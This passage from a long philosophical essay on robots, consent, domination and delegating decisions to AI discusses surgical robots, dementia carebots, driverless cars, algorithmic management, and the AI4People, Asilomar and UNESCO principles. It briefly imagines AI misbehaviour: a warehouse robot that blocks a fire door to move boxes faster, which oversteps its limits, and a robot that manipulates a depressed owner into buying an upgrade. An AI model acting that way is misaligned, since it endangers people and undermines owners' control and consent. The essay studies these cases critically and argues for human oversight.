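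Berzuk and colleagues see an important difference between the two cases. People expect that they can also influence whoever they are talking to, but a robot's friendliness is only a display. A sales robot might also read a customer's face with high-speed cameras and search her social media while talking to her. This would be a good reason to distrust her consent to a purchase, though it hardly applies to a simple robot that smiles and brings a tablet.

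They want designers to narrow the gap between what a robot seems able to do and what it can do, and to protect the user's decision about whether to deal with the robot at all. Manipulation is also a form of power over the user, but a hospital can reduce its effect on consent simply by having staff ask for the patient's permission before the patient meets the robot, and again later when the robot is out of the room.

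### What surgical patients would agree to

Patients may be happy to leave some decisions to a robot but not others. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The interviews were about semi-autonomous robots, which can perform some parts of an operation without the surgeon's direct control. They took place by video, typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and combined open questions with five-point ratings.

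Overall, 56% of the patients were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such surgery. The figure was 43% or 46% (the paper gives both) when the robot would control the instruments, and only 14% when it would make decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted surgeons to keep a high level of control over every part of the operation.

Wu and colleagues found four themes in what the patients said:

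- Patients wanted a thorough consent process, because they had a right to decide what happened to their bodies. They compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect to hear about.
- They worried about new risks, such as malfunctions, hacking and poorly trained staff.
- They wanted a surgeon they trusted to oversee the robot, and all of them expected that surgeon to be in the room. Some feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over.
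- They expected benefits, including greater precision and less tired surgeons.

Almost everyone (98%) wanted to know how the robot would be used, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure.

The researchers contacted 572 people for these 50 interviews, all at one medical centre, and the interviewers described some benefits of the robots beforehand. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to what patients in general would accept. The difference between 56% and 14% is more informative, because the same people gave both answers. If a consent form has a single box for robotic surgery, a patient who ticks it because she would let the robot stitch her up may also seem to have agreed to let it decide whether to cut near a nerve. Her surgeon should ask about the nerve separately, before the anaesthetic.

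### People with dementia

Dementia usually takes away capacity gradually, so asking for consent once is not enough. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, recommends reassessing a patient's capacity over time and asking her whenever she is able to decide. When she is not, a surrogate should try to decide as she would have, guided by her earlier wishes, her values and her best interests.

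Tamir also discusses a sliding scale, on which riskier interventions require more capacity. A companion robot carries few physical risks, which suggests a low requirement, but if it looks and talks like a person, the patient may need a good deal of capacity to realise that it is a machine. Making sure she realises this could destroy the trust that made the robot useful. Tamir would allow only as much deception as the patient's wellbeing requires.

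A person with dementia who thinks her robot companion is human can hardly have consented to a robot. People in the early stages of dementia could, however, say whether they would mind being comforted by a machine they took for a person, and some would not mind.

Earlier wishes can also conflict with later ones. Burton and colleagues describe a fictional heart patient, Joe, who has early dementia and an implanted defibrillator, a device that can restart his heart. Years ago he arranged not to be resuscitated. His doctor now tells him that a restart would be very painful and that his heart would probably keep failing. Joe asks the doctor to turn the device off at his next visit, then changes his mind at home.

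Burton and colleagues leave open whether the doctor should remind Joe of his request. The doctor probably should, when Joe is thinking clearly, and should ask why he changed his mind. If nobody raises the subject, the device will stay on regardless of what Joe wants.

Asking simpler questions can help people with dementia take part in decisions. *What helps, what hinders* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of a robot for group therapy in a German care facility. A resident who attended the therapy joined a focus group of ten to twelve people, including therapists, engineers and an ethicist. The group watched clips of the robot's behaviours, such as telling jokes, and held up green, yellow or red cards to say whether to keep, change or drop each one.

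Judging a clip right after watching it requires much less memory than signing a form about the next six months. One resident could not consent for the others, but each could still refuse. If a patient pushes the robot away, her carers should take that seriously even when she lacks the capacity to consent.

### Bystanders on a shared street

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to driverless cars. Going outside is hardly voluntary consent to the risk, because most of them have no other way to get to work and could withdraw their consent only by staying at home.

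A company might appeal to presumed consent, since pedestrians would probably agree to cars that crash less. Waymo's record makes this plausible, but an overall crash rate is not quite the right evidence because it doesn't show whether pedestrians are safer. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians each year, while driverless cars would injure 20 people in cars and 45 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrians would be worse off, so nobody should presume their consent.

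Requiring every pedestrian's actual consent would not work, because a single refusal could keep driverless cars off a whole city's streets. The same rule would also ban human drivers, since pedestrians never consented to them. A public decision therefore has to replace individual consent on shared streets.

Fortune's *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) called the choices built into these cars "social, societal decisions" and objected to leaving them to a lone programmer on a tight deadline or a lawyer trying to limit the company's liability. It proposed review boards attached to the companies, like those in medicine, with legal standards for their membership and work. Medical review boards usually work alongside individual consent, but for people on the street, these boards would have to replace it.

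Regulators can protect some of what consent protects. They can publish separate injury figures for pedestrians, hold hearings before driverless cars arrive, and restrict the cars later if they perform badly, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. But a majority who mostly drive could vote to put more risk on pedestrians. One safeguard would be a rule that driverless cars may not make the streets more dangerous for pedestrians than human drivers do.

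People need public standards even when they can consent for themselves. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a patient's consent cannot excuse a medical AI system that fails to meet standards of safety and fairness, because patients cannot assess such failures. *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, by Pattinson, Chen and Basu, considers using a driver's consent to divide legal responsibility between her and a partly automated car. But a driver who agrees to take the blame for a crash cannot accept the risk of one on a cyclist's behalf.

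The same division suggests an answer to the tunnel problem. The law should set how much the car must protect the child, and passengers should be free to accept more risk to themselves than the law requires.

### Agreeing to something one cannot stop

Consent can be valid even if a person cannot withdraw it for a time. Patients can validly consent to surgery under anaesthetic, and we do not think an airline passenger is wronged because she cannot get off at 30,000 feet. Both lose control for a limited time that they know about beforehand, and someone else can act for them if something goes wrong. The patients in Nashville wanted a surgeon in the room for much the same reason. A passenger can likewise consent to ride in a car without a steering wheel, especially if she can ask it to pull over.

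Some people want to be unable to overrule a robot on impulse. Suppose that Mia, sober on Monday morning, tells C-bot to bring her no more than two drinks an evening, whatever she says later. Her doctor approves the limit, since sudden withdrawal from alcohol can be dangerous. On Friday she demands a third drink. If C-bot brings it, she can't use the robot to keep her resolution. But if C-bot follows Monday's instruction forever, she can never change the limit. A sensible compromise would let her cancel it with a day's notice, so that she could still revoke her permission, but not on the spur of the moment.

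Jane, another of Millar's invented patients, has no such option. She received a defibrillator almost ten years ago, and it has since saved her life twice. Now she is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants it turned off, because she is afraid it will shock her as she dies, which can feel like a horse's kick to the chest. The physician who oversees the device refuses, saying that deactivating it would be a kind of assisted suicide.

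Jane's original consent was valid, but she gave it when the device could offer her years of life. In intensive care, a change like this would be a reason to ask the patient again, and Jane has already answered. Her physician may sincerely object to switching the device off, which is a reason to let a colleague do it, but the objection does not permit anyone to keep shocking her.

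## When an algorithm comes to dominate the interaction

If Jane's physician relented and switched off her defibrillator, she would escape the shocks, but only because he happened to agree. Some political philosophers think that depending on another person's goodwill makes her less free, even if it turns out well. They call this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with one's choices at will and unchecked, whether or not it does.

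### The kindly master

On a view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the rival view, explains in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans thought having a boss, or *dominus*, made someone unfree. His main example is a Roman slave whose kind and gentle master has a legal right to whip him but leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, this slave has plenty of it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, repeats the Roman answer that a slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows. On this view, free people can choose within a standard range of options, with the law's protection, whatever anyone else wants them to do.

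The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and keep him pleased. The master interferes less and less, so on the non-interference view the slave becomes freer. He is certainly better off, but to become freer he would need a law that reduced the master's power.

One objection to Pettit's view is that the power to interfere is everywhere. Even a carer who would never hurt a patient could push him down the stairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that some feminist philosophers think Pettit's view makes all caring relationships look suspect. One reply is to count only interference that people could carry out without penalty. A carer who would go to prison for hurting a patient has less power over him than one whom nobody checks. This seems right, and it means penalties can reduce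 domination without ending the dependence.

Power also stops being domination if the person subject to it controls it. In an example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he is carrying out her instructions. C-bot is likewise carrying out Mia's instructions if she sets its two-drink limit and can cancel it with a day's notice. She would lose that control if the manufacturer could change the limit without asking her.

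### Whether a machine can be a master

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. On their view, a company may dominate people through a robot, but the robot is just the company's instrument.

Others think that a system can dominate without anyone behind it. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, an essay in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Zsolt Kapelner discusses an example by Gwilym Blunt. A legislator sets up an apartheid system and dies soon afterwards. Automatons then enforce his laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group cannot control the system either, so no master is left, but the people the laws oppress are plainly not free. The system also differs from bad weather, because people made it.

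The dispute matters little for most robots in use today, because somebody can change the program and it is useful to direct complaints to them. Blaming "the system" can let a company avoid responsibility. But if the company has gone bankrupt and its software is still running, Pettit and Lovett's view doesn't easily explain what the people subject to that software have lost.

A future machine with aims of its own might count as an agent, in which case it could be a master on either view, even if it were kind. The philosopher Morgan Luck tests whether this argument extends too far by applying it to God, another superintelligent agent. Someone who accepts the argument could agree that God would dominate us but add that freedom is only one good among others. But then showing that a benevolent machine would dominate us isn't enough to show that we should refuse it.

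### Leading without giving orders

As Kapelner notes, social media algorithms shape people's surroundings so that people tend to act in certain ways. They do this without ordering anyone to read a particular story. A household robot could do the same if, for example, the patient's family replaced her pill robot with one that talks, answers her phone and keeps her diary.

A robot could lead its owner by setting the pace of their interaction. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) describes a robot that calls the emergency services when it thinks its owner has fallen, unless she tells it not to within ten seconds. That may be long enough if she has sat on the floor to look for an earring, but not if she first has to find her hearing aid. If the designer cut the time to two seconds, the owner would still be allowed to cancel the call but would hardly ever manage to.

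The robot could also choose which options the patient sees. Formosa imagines one that decides whether to mention an incoming call based on how important it rates the caller. If it ranks an old friend below the dentist and doesn't mention the friend's call, the patient misses the chance to answer without knowing it. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media, which also select what people see, threaten freedom from unaccountable power.

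Defaults matter too. Formosa distinguishes between "opt in", "opt out" and "no way out". A robot that advises on clothes only when asked is opt-in, and the emergency call is opt-out. If the robot regularly sends its location to the manufacturer and the owner can't stop it, there is no way out. Opting out leaves the owner as free as opting in does in principle, but a person who is tired, confused or shy will usually get whatever the designer picked.

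Fear of blame can lead people to follow an algorithm's recommendation by default. *Digital Normativity* (Fourneret and Yvert, 2019) discusses Belgian judges who decide on early release using an algorithm's estimate of whether the prisoner will reoffend. A judge may ignore the estimate, but if her decision turns out badly, people can say that she overruled a system more objective than any human. Fourneret and Yvert fear that judges will eventually stop disagreeing with the algorithm, and that people who grow up with such systems will not notice that they have lost anything.

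Robots can also persuade people, as one did in the experiment where people tried to quit menial tasks. Formosa cites another experiment, in which people who were socially rejected by a robot had lower self-esteem than both those it accepted and a control group. A robot that can make its owner feel rejected can put pressure on her, though lower self-esteem doesn't mean that she will obey.

Formosa worries more about nudges that bypass people's thinking than about nudges that make them think. A robot that notices its owner is depressed and picks that moment to sell her an upgrade is manipulating her. He is more favourable to a robot that detects very strong emotion and delays carrying out a serious command until its owner has calmed down, though that robot is also overruling her. The delay is like Bob with the keys if she chose it in advance, but if the manufacturer chose it, she has to wait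 for permission to act in her own home.

Each of these influences may be too small to complain about. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, borrows the term "micro-domination" from work on disability to describe how algorithms govern people. The term conveys that uncontrolled power over many trivial choices can add up to something serious. When the patient gets up, whom she talks to and what she hears about first are small matters, but they make up most of her day.

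### Norms that somebody else chose

Many engineers want social robots to follow social norms, so that a robot does not, for example, respond cheerfully when a patient tells it of a grave diagnosis. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, point out that somebody has to choose the norms. A company could build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, which would make users watch their language. A robot standing in for a nurse could tell patients to lose weight without consulting them. Coggins and Steinert consider this paternalistic, because someone has decided what is good for other people and made them comply.

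The swearing robot is a weak example because its maker may only want to avoid complaints from parents, which isn't paternalism, and a user who dislikes it may be able to buy another. The diet robot is more worrying because hospital patients rarely choose their equipment. Domination differs from paternalism because it depends on whether anyone can control the power to interfere, not on the reason for interfering. A hospital robot that pressed patients to buy cake because the cafeteria was losing money would not be paternalistic, but it could dominate them just as much.

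Users could vote on the norms, but if a norm wins by 51% to 49%, the robot will treat almost half of them in a way they rejected. Surveys can mislead too, because people often go along with norms they privately dislike. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who joined in binge drinking because they wrongly believed their friends approved of it. Norms can also change within weeks, as handshaking did during the Covid pandemic, and a robot that sticks to an old norm may make it look more popular than it is.

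Coggins and Steinert recommend involving users, including people from marginalised groups, in the design and asking them whether they endorse a norm or only follow it because others expect them to. This should produce better robots, but a patient who arrives on the ward two years later will have taken no part in those discussions, so she also needs a way to change the settings.

### What a robot can give back

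Formosa argues that leaving some decisions to a robot can give a person more time for what she cares about, so a robot's decisions do not always reduce her own. His example is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that steers itself can make the tea while she reads. She would have more control if she steered it around the cat by remote control, but she would have to put down the novel.

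Formosa thinks social robots can support autonomy in three ways. They can give people access to more valuable activities. They can strengthen the abilities that autonomy requires, for instance by encouraging someone who has stopped trusting herself. And they can help people make choices that are more truly their own, perhaps by pointing out a bias or talking through the pros and cons.

Each benefit has a corresponding harm. A robot that picks a child's school takes over an important choice, and Formosa thinks the parents lose some autonomy even if they asked it to choose and it chose well. People who rely on robots for most decisions may lose the skill of deciding, and a robot that watches or manipulates its owner can make her choices less her own. Formosa also argues that robots can make autonomy more fragile, since a faulty software update could leave Sally without her tea, and that they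 can treat people disrespectfully by deceiving or using them.

The idea of domination can count in the robot's favour here. Before it came, Sally may have depended on a neighbour who could stop visiting whenever he liked. Now she depends on a company, which might be easier to control if she has a contract and a regulator enforces it. But a company can also cut off thousands of customers at once, and it may be harder to persuade than the neighbour. The robot could still greatly increase the freedom of a disabled person who has spent years fitting her life around other people's convenience. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, a 2020 chapter by Danaher, concludes that algorithmic governance can be both "emancipatory and enslaving".

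### Rule by algorithms

Algocracy is Danaher's word for government that relies on algorithms to make or shape public decisions. In an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he discusses Hoye and Monaghan's argument that non-domination explains what is wrong with algocracy better than the usual liberal theories of freedom do.

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. As Kapelner explains the argument, a legitimate authority must decide on grounds that all reasonable citizens can endorse. If even experts can't find out how an algorithm reached a decision, citizens can reasonably suspect that it relied on grounds they would reject.

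Kapelner doubts that this is enough. He imagines algorithms that take over all political decisions without human supervision, produce much better results than people would, and respect constitutional rights. They do not form a single mind, and their makers cannot control or precisely predict their decisions. Kapelner thinks we demand a public justification from rulers because they place themselves above other people. His algorithms have no will to impose, so under them nobody rules anybody. This argument works only in his imagined case, because real officials choose and adjust the systems they use, and citizens can demand reasons from those officials.

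Kapelner then gives his own argument against the arrangement, which concerns freedom:

1. A person can be unfree because her will has no effect on something important, even if nobody else's will takes its place. Suppose a scientist puts a chip in someone's brain that makes all his career decisions at random, and then never interferes with him again. The scientist is not choosing his career, but he is less free.
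2. Under rule by algorithms, citizens' wishes have no effect on the laws they live under.
3. This is unlike our inability to breathe in outer space, because people made the arrangement and could change it.
4. So rule by algorithms takes away some of their freedom, even if it gives them better laws.

The third step causes some trouble for the conclusion. If citizens can vote next year to switch the algorithms off, their wishes still count for something, and the algorithms look more like a civil service they have hired. Kapelner could fairly reply that citizens may be able to abolish a government without having a say in what it does, just as a tenant who can move out may have no say over the heating. But this reply makes the loss a matter of degree, and citizens could reduce it by keeping some decisions, such as the level of taxes, for themselves.

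The chip's victim has also lost more than a citizen would. He lost the freedom to choose his own career, while citizens would lose a share in collective control, where a single vote among 40 million almost never changes a tax. Kapelner says that we can't trade freedom for efficiency or growth, but this seems too strong as a rule for every part of government. If an algorithm could halve hospital deaths by allocating beds, most people would happily give up their say in how beds are allocated.

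### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

Some workers are already subject to something like Blunt's automatons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses and delivery firms where "algo-bosses" have replaced human managers. The algorithm assigns work and can cut a worker's paid hours or dismiss him if he misses standards it generated. Workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. A worker who learns what the algorithm rewards may escape the penalties, but he remains under its power, like the slave who studied his master's moods.

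Capasso holds that authority at work can be legitimate, but becomes domination when it structurally subordinates one side to the other. Unlike Blunt's legislator, a warehouse owner is alive and can change the software. A supervisor on the warehouse floor may be unable to change a worker's target, but someone at head office can.

Filippo Santoni de Sio devotes a chapter of *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* to algorithmic domination and workers' freedom. In *The future of work*, he and two colleagues argue that paying a basic income to people who lose out from AI is not enough, and that inclusive public judgment should govern how the technology develops. O'Shea's *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* would combine an unconditional basic income with workplace democracy and public ownership.

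A basic income makes it easier for a driver to quit if an algorithm treats him badly, because he can still pay the rent. But Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that being able to leave or complain ("exit" and "voice") is not enough, because AI management can also weaken workers' equal power and collective bargaining. If every warehouse in town uses the same software, a worker who leaves one will be managed by it at the next. A union that can negotiate over the software may help him more than being able to quit.

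### Rules, officials and the power to change them

Human decision-makers dominate people too. A carer who decides each morning whether a patient gets a bath has considerable uncontrolled power over the patient, and so does a manager who gives the best shifts to his friends. Replacing them with a machine that follows fixed rules could make people freer. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is less arbitrary the more reliably it is controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. A robot that offers a bath at nine every day, as everyone has agreed, meets this standard better than a carer who decides each morning.

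This defence of fixed rules works for simple robots. It doesn't cover a learning system whose rules nobody knows, or a company that can rewrite the rules overnight. According to the encyclopedia, rules that change daily are no better than no rules. Known rules also aren't enough for a good life. Someone whose robot regulated every minute of her day by a published timetable might escape domination, but she would have almost no choices left, so non-interference still matters.

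On the other main account, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. They do not have to approve each decision, since no set of rules covers every case and any government has to leave officials some discretion. Pettit and others therefore want citizens to be able to contest decisions. Officials should have to give reasons that people can examine, everyone should have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body should hear the objections.

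For the robot that screens the patient's calls, this might mean listing the calls it held back and why, so her daughter could go through the list with her. If the manufacturer refused to change the ranking, the patient could complain to someone outside the company with the power to order a change. She should be able to complain by telephone if she can't write. She should also be able to switch to another company's robot without losing her diary or contacts.

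A button that overrides the robot would give her much less. It could stop an emergency call, but it couldn't put through a friend's call that she never heard about. She would also have to know when to press it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that a radiologist who sees a patient move or breathe during a scan knows that the image will be poor. Most AI systems give no such sign, so their users cannot easily tell when to question them. If the manufacturer can remove the button in the next update, she has it only as long as the company chooses, just as a slave with a kind master is left alone only as long as the master chooses.

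An override button is not always necessary to prevent domination. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no way to overrule it, but she can take the bus next time, and a regulator who answers to voters can ban the fleet. The taxi company may have less uncontrolled power over her than a care robot's maker has over the robot's owner, even if the robot has an override button.

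## The freedom to delegate a decision and to take it back

The best-known principle about handing decisions to machines protects freedoms like a taxi passenger's freedom to take the bus next time. It comes from AI4People, a European project whose expert committee, led by Luciano Floridi, compared six earlier sets of principles for AI and tried to combine them.

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) argues that people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to take. They can make a decision themselves, or cede it when "overriding reasons, such as efficacy" outweigh the loss of control. Any decision they cede should remain "overridable in principle", so that they can take it back later. *AI4People* calls this a "decide-to-delegate" model, and gives the example of a pilot who can turn off the automatic pilot and take full control of the aeroplane.

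The model leaves people free to delegate almost anything. A woman could let a program choose her meals, her investments and even her career, as long as she could take those choices back. Floridi and colleagues add that people need to know how an AI system would act in their place before they decide whether to use it. They also call for public consultation on which decisions nobody should delegate, but do not list any.

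### The Asilomar and UNESCO texts

One of the six sets was the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed with attendees of its January 2017 conference. Conn (2017) discusses the principle on human control in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*. Under this principle, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", with the aim of accomplishing objectives that people have chosen.

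The Asilomar wording includes no power to take a decision back. A town council that voted to put a program in charge of its budget forever would have chosen how and whether to delegate, but it would have broken the AI4People principle. The Asilomar wording is stricter in requiring the machine to serve human objectives, which is close to Moor's rule that computers should never decide our basic goals.

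UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which member states apply voluntarily, also lets people choose whether to delegate. Paragraph 36 states that they may rely on AI because it works well, but the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. Unlike the other two texts, it singles out certain decisions, stating that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" in those cases and where a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse.

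Paragraph 26 covers more decisions than paragraph 36 and omits the qualifier "as a rule", but it only calls for a person to make the final decision, so a machine could do all the work before that. If a driverless car has half a second to brake for a child, paragraph 36 leaves room for an exception. Taken literally, paragraph 26 would have the car wait for a person, who couldn't respond in time to save the child.

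It would be better to count approval in advance as the final determination only when there is no time for a person to decide. If approving the car were enough by itself, a hospital could also claim that people made the final determination when they approved a machine that switches off life support, which is surely the kind of case UNESCO had in mind.

Paragraph 26 fills a gap in the AI4People principle, because taking back a delegation doesn't undo what the machine has already done. A family can revoke a care robot's access to the medicine drawer, but they can't take back a tablet that the patient has already swallowed. The freedom to decide again therefore doesn't protect people when a single decision can do permanent harm. Paragraph 26 is too broad, though, if it covers every irreversible decision, including minor ones that people don't want to be consulted about, such as throwing out a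 stale loaf of bread.

### In principle or in practice

The right to take a decision back from a robot may be of little use if people can no longer do the work themselves. For example, a hospital might have a robot prepare all its chemotherapy doses for fifteen years. The board could vote to end the arrangement at any time, but if only two of the forty pharmacists had ever prepared a dose by hand, the hospital would then have to stop treating most of its cancer patients.

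Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, lists this loss of competence among the risks of routinely handing tasks to AI. Floridi and colleagues also warn that a loss of skill in diagnosis or aviation could be dangerous if the AI fails or someone attacks it. A hospital that wants to be able to take the work back has to spend staff time keeping its pharmacists in practice, perhaps by having them prepare one dose in twenty.

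Speed can also make an override impossible. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that people are "simply not quick enough" to respond to events in algorithmic trading. People can't overrule a single trade in time, but the firm can still withdraw its trading program when the day's trading ends. Moor's car is similar if the public can later order the steering wheels put back, even though nobody inside may overrule it. This difference between overruling one decision and ending the delegation is hard to see in the example of the pilot, because turning off the automatic pilot does both.

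It is also unclear how many decisions the principle covers. Floridi and colleagues write that people should "always" keep the power to decide, but also that human choice needs protection "at least for significant decisions". People may disagree about what is significant. A manufacturer might consider it trivial which phone calls a robot announces, but a patient who never gets a friend's calls as a result would consider it significant.

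The same decision can also be trivial at one moment and serious the next. Where a walking robot puts its foot hardly matters on an empty pavement, but it matters a lot beside a sleeping baby. Nobody could therefore sort all of a robot's decisions into trivial and serious ones in advance. A more practical approach is for people to keep the power to end any delegation, however trivial, and to insist on overriding individual decisions only where they know that the stakes are high and there is time to step in.

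### Whose freedom it is

Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, points out that the decide-to-delegate model doesn't specify which humans hold the power. They could be users, operators, citizens or everybody, and designers and governments would have to do very different things in each case.

Several people could claim the power to take back the care robot's decisions. The patient takes the medicine, her daughter has the password, the company runs the software, and a regulator can order the robot off the market. If the patient wants the robot gone and her daughter wants it to stay, the decide-to-delegate principle doesn't settle who should win, because it requires only that "humans" be able to decide again. The patient should win if she is capable of deciding, because it is her body and her home, but that follows from what consent requires rather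 than from the principle.

The user and the person affected may also be strangers with opposed interests. An employer who screens job applicants with a program, and can ignore its scores at will, has all the freedom that the AI4People principle requires, but the applicants have none. They can't reasonably demand the power to overrule the program themselves, since each would choose herself. They can, however, reasonably ask for a person to review the decision. UNESCO recommends something like this in paragraph 38 for decisions that affect people's rights and freedoms. The people affected should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision.

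Even that would usually come too late for bystanders, such as pedestrians near driverless cars. Paragraph 35 therefore extends human oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight".

### Whether the principle forbids anything

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that it isn't clear what violating the Asilomar principle would even mean. AI is a human creation, he said, so what could it decide that a human had not "in some sense" delegated to it? Spelled out, his objection has four steps:

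1. Every AI system runs because people built it and switched it on.
2. People who build a machine and switch it on delegate to it whatever it then decides.
3. So people have delegated every decision that a machine makes.
4. The principle forbids only decisions that nobody delegated, so it forbids nothing.

The second step fails because delegating a decision ordinarily means giving someone the power to make it. A man who leaves his gate open may be to blame when his dog bites the postman, but he has not delegated the decision to bite. Similarly, a warehouse robot told to move boxes quickly might learn that it can move more per hour by stacking them against the fire door. Its owners never gave it the power to decide to block an exit, and they may not know that it has made that decision.

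Greene then suggested a reading that gives the principle some content. He said we don't mind machines making decisions as long as we have decided to let them. Someone who operates a legged robot knowingly lets it choose where each foot lands, as long as its choices don't conflict with a higher-level command. On this reading, the walking robot is acceptable and the warehouse robot is not.

The person who delegates a decision must also be entitled to do so. In Millar's example, the designers of the care robot C-bot knowingly let it ration Mia's drinks, but only Mia was entitled to delegate that decision.

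Greene also asked a harder question: "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money, because the employee takes that for granted. Greene thought the principle would be especially hard to apply once AI systems worked in the same flexible, open-ended way, as many now do.

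Language models have learned many of these unspoken assumptions from human writing. A model asked to find cheaper medicine is unlikely to suggest robbing a pharmacy. But its owner can't check in advance which assumptions it has learned, and may discover that one is missing only when the machine acts. With employees, the law helps to fill the gaps. An employee who bribes an official has gone beyond his authority even if nobody ever mentioned bribes. Courts could apply the same idea to machines, which would help to settle who pays afterwards but would not stop the bribe. A bounded context does more to prevent harm because it also rules out actions the owner forgot to mention.

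### Asking a friend to do the shopping

Delegating a decision is compatible with a person's autonomy, even though she no longer makes the decision herself, as long as the delegation is voluntary and rests on informed consent. Prunkl thinks this is true whether the delegate is a person or an AI system. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Prunkl thinks she has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him and nobody will force her to eat what he buys.

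This conclusion relies on an account of autonomy with two parts, authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs and values are her own and do not come from manipulation. She has agency when she can act on them and has meaningful options. John's trip to the shops does not threaten his authenticity or his agency.

The example is persuasive partly because Sarah can reverse so much of what she has done. She can leave the sardines John bought uneaten and do her own shopping next week. The example would be less persuasive if John had shopped for her for six years, and in that time the shop on her street had closed and she had stopped driving. She could still dismiss him, but she might go hungry if she did.

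Prunkl considers a milder version of this, in which Sarah really has no time and must ask John for help. She argues that depending on something doesn't by itself make a person less autonomous. Everyone depends on other people, and on things like electricity, so what matters is whether a dependency is legitimate and morally defensible. That seems right, but the example doesn't show how to tell which dependencies meet that standard. One reasonable test is whether Sarah could make another arrangement without more hardship than she could bear.

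The example also concerns only the person who delegates. Sarah might have a flatmate who is allergic to nuts and eats from the same fridge, but who never asked John to choose his food. Prunkl herself mentions that an automated decision can seriously reduce a loan applicant's options in life. The bank handed that decision to a program voluntarily and knowingly, so its own autonomy is intact, but this does not protect the applicant. Prunkl thinks such harm comes from how and where people use a system, not from its running without supervision.

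### The duty to keep checking

After six years, Sarah ought at least to have looked at some of John's receipts. Kuflik, in *Computers in control*, argued in 1999 that people may hand decisions to an expert but may not stop overseeing the arrangement. His reasoning can be put like this:

1. It can be reasonable to defer to greater expertise, whether it belongs to a person or a computer.
2. It remains reasonable only while the expert does what people authorised it to do.
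3. Finite and fallible people design computers, so nobody can assume that a computer will keep doing so.
4. People who defer to one must therefore be prepared to review its work, at least periodically, and to revoke its authority if necessary.

Kuflik calls this "background-oversight" responsibility. It is more demanding than the decide-to-delegate principle, which gives people a power they never have to use. A man who hasn't opened a statement from his investment program in ten years has neglected this responsibility, even though he is free to cancel the program at any time.

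People defer to experts because they can't do the work themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check it. A patient can't tell whether her surgeon ties good knots, but somebody else can count how many of the surgeon's patients die, so the duty doesn't require each person to do her own checking. Sometimes even an expert couldn't do it alone. Suppose a software update raises a care robot's error rate from 1 delivery in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A family that checks all 30 deliveries in a month still has a 74% chance of finding no errors. A company that pools the records of 1,000 such homes would expect about 300 errors that month instead of 30, and could hardly miss the change. This kind of oversight has to be partly public, if only because the company may prefer not to publish the count.

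Reviewers can also make mistakes and revoke the authority of a machine that was doing better than they would. How well people oversee machines in practice is a question for experiments, but such mistakes are less of a problem for Kuflik's duty than for a rule that someone must approve every decision, because periodic reviewers can examine hundreds of cases without hurrying and don't need to take control suddenly. They do need to understand the work. Kuflik warned that people who rely on programmed computers so much that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs will magnify their own fallibility.

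If the reviewer is another machine, somebody has to check that machine too. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, told Conn that she didn't know how we could trust a system vastly smarter than us, since the usual methods of verification no longer seem to work. If nobody could review such a system, Kuflik's argument implies that nobody should defer to it, however good its decisions were. If the system could cure cancer, following this rule could mean losing the cure. But people can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning. Doctors can test a new drug on volunteers even if nobody understands how the machine found it. Nobody could test a plan to reorganise a whole country's economy this way, because there is no comparable country to serve as a control.

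### What the law gives to the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It generally forbids organisations to leave a decision about someone entirely to a computer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, she can still contest the decision, give her side and ask for a person to intervene.

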